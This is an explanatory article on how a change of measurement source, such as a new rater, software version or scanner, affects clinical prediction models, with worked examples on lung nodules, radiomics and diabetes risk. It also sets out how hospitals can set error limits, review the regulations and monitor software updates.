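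A medical student, a PhD student, an abdominal radiologist and a neural network each outlined the lesions. One of the students outlined everything twice, with an overlap of 0.80 between attempts. The overlap between different people averaged 0.69. The radiologist tended to draw loose outlines and the network tight ones. The network missed eight lesions, for which the researchers used the radiologist's outlines.

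They calculated 564 features from each outline and used a program to search for the best way to combine them. They repeated the training and testing on 100 random splits, keeping each patient's lesions together.

| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for testing | Correction | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | Medical student | None | 0.69 (0.56–0.82) |
| PhD student | PhD student | None | 0.66 (0.53–0.79) |
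| Radiologist | Radiologist | None | 0.72 (0.59–0.83) |
| Network | Network | None | 0.66 (0.54–0.79) |
| All three people | Network | Multi-rater training | 0.69 (0.57–0.81) |
| All three people | Network | The same, with the 263 features whose ICC was above 0.75 | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) |
| All three people | Network | The same, with the 166 features whose ICC was above 0.90 | 0.65 (0.53–0.77) |
| All three people | Network | Multi-rater training and ComBat by scanner maker | 0.64 (0.40–0.88) |
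| All three people | Network | Multi-rater training and ComBat by maker and slice thickness | 0.63 (0.38–0.87) |

In multi-rater training, each lesion appears three times, once with each person's outline. This favours features that predict the growth pattern regardless of who drew the outline. Starmans and colleagues conclude that their model generalised well to the network's outlines, which were not used in training.

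The AUC of 0.69 shows that a model trained on people's outlines can work about as well on the network's outlines as the single-rater models did on their own raters' outlines. It doesn't show that using three raters helped, because the study never tested a single-rater model on another rater's outlines. Multi-rater training would look valuable if the radiologist's model had dropped to 0.58 on the network's outlines, but if that model had also reached 0.69, the other two raters would have added nothing. The eight outlines borrowed from the radiologist, who was one of the training raters, also made the test slightly easier.

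The same gap affects the ICC results. Starmans and colleagues suggest that filtering made no difference because multi-rater training had already made the model robust. But the filter might equally have failed to help a single-rater model. The intervals were so wide that the study could not have detected a modest effect of either method.

The researchers used ComBat to correct for scanner maker and slice thickness, so it did not test correction for raters. The scans came from 37 scanners, and two of the three makers left in the analysis had only 16 each. That may be why the intervals doubled in width. When the researchers added the growth pattern to ComBat as a covariate, performance became nearly perfect. They rejected this result because the adjustment had used the test patients' growth patterns, which the model was meant to predict.

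A better test could follow de Jong and colleagues, who leave out one study at a time when fitting a model and then test it on that study. With four sets of outlines, developers could leave out each source in turn, train the multi-rater model on the other three together and separate models on each alone, and test them all on the left-out source's outlines of new patients. For example, testing on the network's outlines would show whether combining the student's, PhD student's and radiologist's outlines works better than using any one of them alone.

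## Deciding whether a new source is acceptable, and checking it after updates

Some error remains whether or not a hospital corrects for a new measurement source, so the hospital has to decide how much is acceptable. It should set limits before seeing the results, because even a large loss of accuracy can look acceptable once the hospital has paid for the software. The limits should reflect how much each kind of error harms patients.

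### Turning harm into limits

A treatment threshold already contains a judgement about harm. If a clinic orders further tests at a cancer risk of 5%, it is willing to test 19 people without cancer to find one person with it. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to combine correct and false positives in one number:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × threshold / (1 − threshold)) / number of patients

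In the Brock comparison, using the software readings would detect about five more cancers per 1,000 people screened but cause about 160 more false alarms. If missing one cancer does as much harm as 19 false alarms, 160 false alarms do as much harm as missing 8.4 cancers, so switching to the software without adjusting the model would do more harm than good. A clinic that considered missing one cancer worse than 35 false alarms would disagree, but it should then use a threshold below 3%.

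The same exchange rate limits how far sensitivity and specificity may fall. Suppose the clinic can accept a loss equivalent to one missed cancer per 1,000 people screened, 39 of whom have cancer. Sensitivity may then fall by 1/39, or 2.6 percentage points, if specificity is unchanged, or specificity may fall by 19/961, or 2.0 points, if sensitivity is unchanged. Detecting changes this small takes a large study. The Brock comparison, with 239 cancers, measured the change in sensitivity to within about 6 points either way. Reducing that margin to 2.6 points would take about 1,300 cancers.

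Calibration matters most near the decision threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a clinic that offers a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, many of the biopsies will be unnecessary. Suppose the doctors would accept a biopsy threshold anywhere between 8% and 12.5% true risk. In odds, 10% is 0.111, 8% is 0.087 and 12.5% is 0.143. The doctors would therefore tolerate predicted odds near the threshold that are up to 28% too high or 22% too low, which is an error of about 0.25 in either direction on the log-odds scale.

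Dividing this limit by a model's coefficient converts it to millimetres. The Mayo lung nodule model adds 0.1274 to the log-odds per millimetre, so the limit allows an offset of 2.0 mm. In the invented model for the six nodule patients, the odds double every 2 mm, so the limit allows only 0.7 mm. A program that reads 1 mm too high would therefore be acceptable for the Mayo model but not for the invented one.

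A limit on the AUC is harder to connect to harm, because the AUC covers every threshold. Some researchers call a model validated if its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or if the new confidence interval includes the original AUC. Van Calster and colleagues reject both rules as lacking a scientific basis. The second rule is also easier to pass with a small study, because the interval is wider. If the original AUC was 0.80 and a new study with 20 patients in each outcome group finds 0.72, the 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.88, so the model passes. With 200 patients in each group, the interval narrows to 0.67 to 0.77 and the model fails.

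A validator can instead calculate how a loss of AUC would affect sensitivity. In the earlier example with group averages 1.2 SD apart, the AUC is 0.80, and a cut-off with 80% specificity has 64% sensitivity. If the AUC falls by 0.05, the margin used in the bladder cancer study, sensitivity at the same specificity drops to 55%. A clinic that would not accept missing another nine of every 100 cancers needs a smaller margin.

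### How many patients a reclassification limit needs

Reclassification needs a separate limit for each direction, because losing a useful treatment and starting an unnecessary one do different harm. It also needs enough patients. For a proportion p in n patients, the 95% margin is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the Toronto kidney study, 42 of 308 patients (13.6%) changed risk class when the radiologist used the ellipsoid formula instead of outlining. The margin is 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 17%. A hospital with a limit of 15% could not tell from this study whether the formula met it. Solving the equation for n gives the number of patients needed for a margin of 2 points:

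n = 1.96² × 0.136 × 0.864 / 0.02² ≈ 1,130

For treatment, the key figure is the 7 of 205 patients (3.4%) who qualified for tolvaptan by outlining but not by the formula. The interval is about 1.7% to 6.9%, using Wilson's method, which suits small proportions better. If the hospital's limit were 5%, the study would again be too small to rule out a rate above it, even though the observed rate is lower. Narrowing the margin to 1 percentage point would take about 1,270 patients who qualify by outlining.

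### Estimating the effect before any diagnoses are available

Hospitals often have to choose a source before they have diagnoses for any patients measured with it. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* describes a seven-step method for this situation. It uses the example of the diabetes model whose users would switch from measured to self-reported body mass index (BMI).

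| Step | Diabetes example |
|---|---|
| 1. State what the model predicts, for whom and from which measurements | Six-year risk of type 2 diabetes in Asian adults at a preventive check-up, from age, BMI, triglyceride and fasting glucose |
| 2. Compare the measurement methods in the validation data with those planned for the clinic | Validation used scales and a measuring tape; patients in the clinic will report their own weight and height |
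| 3. Choose one input that will differ | BMI |
| 4. Write an equation for the difference | Reported BMI = offset + scale × measured BMI + random error |
| 5. Find plausible values in published studies | Offset −1 to 0, scale 0.9 to 1, random error with an SD of 0 to 1.5 |
| 6. Simulate the new measurements and rerun the model | Replace the BMI of people in the validation data with simulated values |
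| 7. Report the effect on performance | AUC hardly changes; average predicted risk is wrong by a factor of up to about 1.5 |

The validation data came from 15,464 people at a Japanese hospital, 192 of whom developed diabetes within six years. The original model predicted about twice as many cases as occurred. The researchers therefore recalibrated it before step 6, which brought the ratio of observed to expected cases to 1.02. Otherwise, they could not have separated the effect of self-reported BMI from the model's existing overprediction.

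The paper describes the predicted risks in step 7 as too high, but its equation suggests they should be too low. With an offset of −1 and a scale of 0.9, a measured BMI of 25 becomes 21.5, and a lower BMI should lower the predicted risk of diabetes. The direction matters when a hospital compares the result with its limits, because underestimated risks lead to missed cases and overestimated risks lead to unnecessary treatment.

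The same steps work for an imaging model. Suppose the hospital uses the invented nodule model, with its limit of 0.7 mm, and published studies suggest that a new program reads nodules 0 to 1 mm larger than the developers' source. The program would be acceptable at the lower end of that range but not at the upper end, so the hospital needs a better estimate of the offset. When the literature has too little information, the paper suggests a small measurement study, which is likely to be less work than a full validation. If the whole range had been within the limit, the hospital could have used the program and monitored the results.

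A validator should simulate combinations of offset, scale and random error, because their effects can cancel or reinforce each other. In the paper's survival simulations, some combinations made the model less accurate than giving everyone the average risk. Software can also hide an offset. Many functions in R, a statistics program, automatically centre a model's inputs on the new data, which removes much of the average difference, but a clinic is unlikely to centre its inputs this way.

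The method has narrower uses than a paired test with diagnoses because it changes only one input and assumes the error is the same in people with and without the disease. It would therefore fail to detect when a program outlines healthy organs well but diseased ones badly.

### What the standards require

Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, researchers should define every input and explain how and when they measured it. If an input depends on subjective judgement, they should also describe the qualifications and demographic characteristics of the people who assessed it. Researchers validating a model should list any differences between the inputs in the development and evaluation data. No item specifically requires the version of the measuring software or the agreement between raters, so a paper can follow the checklist and still leave out details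 that change the measurement.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging such studies. One is "Were predictors defined and assessed in a similar way for all participants?" The answer is yes for a validation study that measures everyone with the same program, even if that program reads 2 mm higher than the developers' source. A reviewer can still raise the problem under applicability, which covers whether the "definition, preprocessing, assessment, or timing of assessment" of the inputs matches the intended use. Another question is whether raters assessed the inputs without knowing the outcome. None of the 34 mentions software versions or differences between raters.

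The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more specific about measurement in *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), which lists the software version and manual segmentation among possible sources of error. It recommends that manufacturers set acceptance criteria in advance and test fully automated tools more thoroughly than tools whose output a user can correct. For manual tools, warnings "should note that variability in device output can be expected across users". Manufacturers may depart from these recommendations if their approach satisfies the law.

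The guidance covers the measurement but not the risk that a model calculates from it. The FDA's example of an acceptance criterion is a bias below 10% for lesions of 3 to 20 mm. In the Brock model, the 70-year-old woman with an 8 mm nodule has a risk of 6.0%. A program that measures the nodule almost 10% too small would give her a risk of about 4.4%, and one that measures it almost 10% too large would give her about 7.8%. Both programs meet the criterion, but they put her on opposite sides of a 5% threshold.

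FDA's separate guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how a manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can have future changes reviewed in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan listing the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

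The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), says a plan may cover new makes, models or versions of the imaging system that supplies a device's input. It also says manufacturers should compare each new version of the device with both the original and the latest one, and should not release a change that fails its acceptance criteria. Comparing with the original catches gradual drift. If three updates each add 0.5 mm to a measurement, each passes a 0.7 mm limit when compared only with the version before it, but the third is 1.5 mm above the original.

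FDA also asks manufacturers how they will account for variation between readers when clinicians' interpretations serve as the reference standard. This request applies to the labels used to test the device and does not require a new test when a hospital changes who measures its scans.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to make measuring devices accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and to state the limits of accuracy. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it and the first conformity assessment covered it. These provisions concern the companies that supply a product, and do not specifically require a hospital to retest a model when the hospital changes its raters.

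Under both the American and European rules, a company can test its diameter measurements properly without ever running them through a published risk formula. A hospital that enters those measurements into such a formula therefore has to test the combination itself.

### The routine after approval

The hospital should first turn off automatic updates and save the software version and the rater's identity with every measurement. Another hospital with the same product may have a different version, because the FDA's 2024 guidance allows plans in which updates differ between sites.

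Testing updates requires a stored set of scans. It should include small and large organs, patients near the treatment threshold, and scans the software has handled badly before. Before installing an update, staff measure the set with the new version and compare the results with those from the original and current versions. They then run the risk model on all three sets of measurements and count the patients who cross the treatment threshold between versions.

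Because both versions measure the same scans, even a modest set can detect a small offset. If the differences between two versions have an SD of 0.8 mm, 60 scans give the average difference to within 0.2 mm. Sixty scans are less useful for finding rare failures. If none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 scans without a failure.

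A stored set of scans can become less useful over time. Developers who see the results repeatedly may adjust the program to suit those scans, so the hospital should keep some of the scans private. It should also add scans whenever it changes its scanner or starts seeing different patients.

Raters need a similar check. A new rater can measure part of the stored set before starting work. Existing raters can remeasure some of those scans each year, mixed in with their normal cases so that the raters do not take extra care with them. If software supplies the first outline, raters should measure some of the scans without that outline.

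Between these checks, the hospital can track the average and spread of measurements for each rater and tool. Van Calster and colleagues describe an ovarian tumour study that did this for 2,407 patients, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. Individual clinicians recorded hormonal therapy use in about 0 to 20% of their patients. A follow-up survey found that those with high rates had asked patients about it more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

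Routine averages are less sensitive than a stored set because patients differ. If nodule diameters vary between patients with an SD of 3 mm, the hospital would need about 840 new patients to match the precision of the 60 stored scans. A change in the average may also come from the patients. Comparing sources over the same period helps to find the cause, as in this invented example:

| Source | Average before the update | Average after |
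|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1, with the program | 9.2 mm | 10.0 mm |
| Radiologist 2, with the program | 9.4 mm | 10.1 mm |
| Radiologist 3, with calipers | 9.3 mm | 9.3 mm |

If the hospital assigns scans to radiologists regardless of how the nodules look, the update is the likely cause. A change in the patients would have raised all three averages, and a change in one radiologist's habits would have affected only that person's.

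As diagnoses become available, the hospital should check calibration as well as the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, in 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 and showed no steady decline. Patients and surgical care had also changed, so measurement was not the only possible cause, but a new source with an offset would produce the same pattern.

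The hospital can agree in advance which events call for a new check:

| Event | First check |
|---|---|
| New software version, setting or operating system | Measure the stored set again and rerun the model |
| New rater | Have that person measure part of the stored set |
| New scanner or scanning protocol | Measure recent scans from both scanners and look for offsets and failures |
| One source's average moves beyond the limit while the others stay the same | Have another source measure the same recent scans |
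| More failed outlines or manual corrections | Review the scans by eye |
| Predicted and observed numbers of cases move apart | Check calibration separately for each source |

If a check finds a difference beyond the limits, the hospital keeps the old source where it can, or applies a correction and tests it. The hospital needs to retest the model against diagnoses if the error seems to depend on the disease, or if the new source changes many inputs at once, as a new outline does in a radiomic model.

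### Repeated validation and its cost

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever validated once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. In one of their examples, researchers tested a model for predicting death in hospital from COVID-19 in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but in a new cohort it could range from 0.63 to 0.87, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths could range from 0.23 to 1.89. They point out that even dozens of good results would not guarantee that a model works at the next hospital. They recommend validating a model locally before use, then monitoring and updating it.

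One objection to testing each combination of radiologist and software separately is the number of people required. A hospital with ten radiologists and three programs has 30 combinations, and updating each program twice a year would create 60 new ones. A rule of thumb calls for at least 100 patients in the smaller outcome group. If 3.9% of screened people have lung cancer, each test would need about 2,600 people, and testing all 60 new combinations would take more than 150,000 people a year. Many of the software versions would be out of date before the results were available.

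Most changes do not need a full validation. Software can remeasure 60 stored scans overnight without any new patients or diagnoses. A radiologist who measures 20 nodules a year at two minutes each spends 40 minutes on the task. The hospital can reserve tests that require diagnoses for changes that exceed its limits, or for errors that a comparison of measurements cannot predict.

A hospital that kept FreeSurfer 5.3 only to avoid testing an update would also keep that version's frequent errors in outlining the pallidum. If the hospital's model depends on volumes from version 5.3, it could adapt the model to a newer version of FreeSurfer and test the two together.

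Hospitals can also share much of the work of checking software. If several use the same version and settings, one can compare that version with the previous one and publish the results, and the others need only a smaller check on their own computers and scans. They cannot share the work of checking raters in this way, because each hospital has different people measuring its scans.
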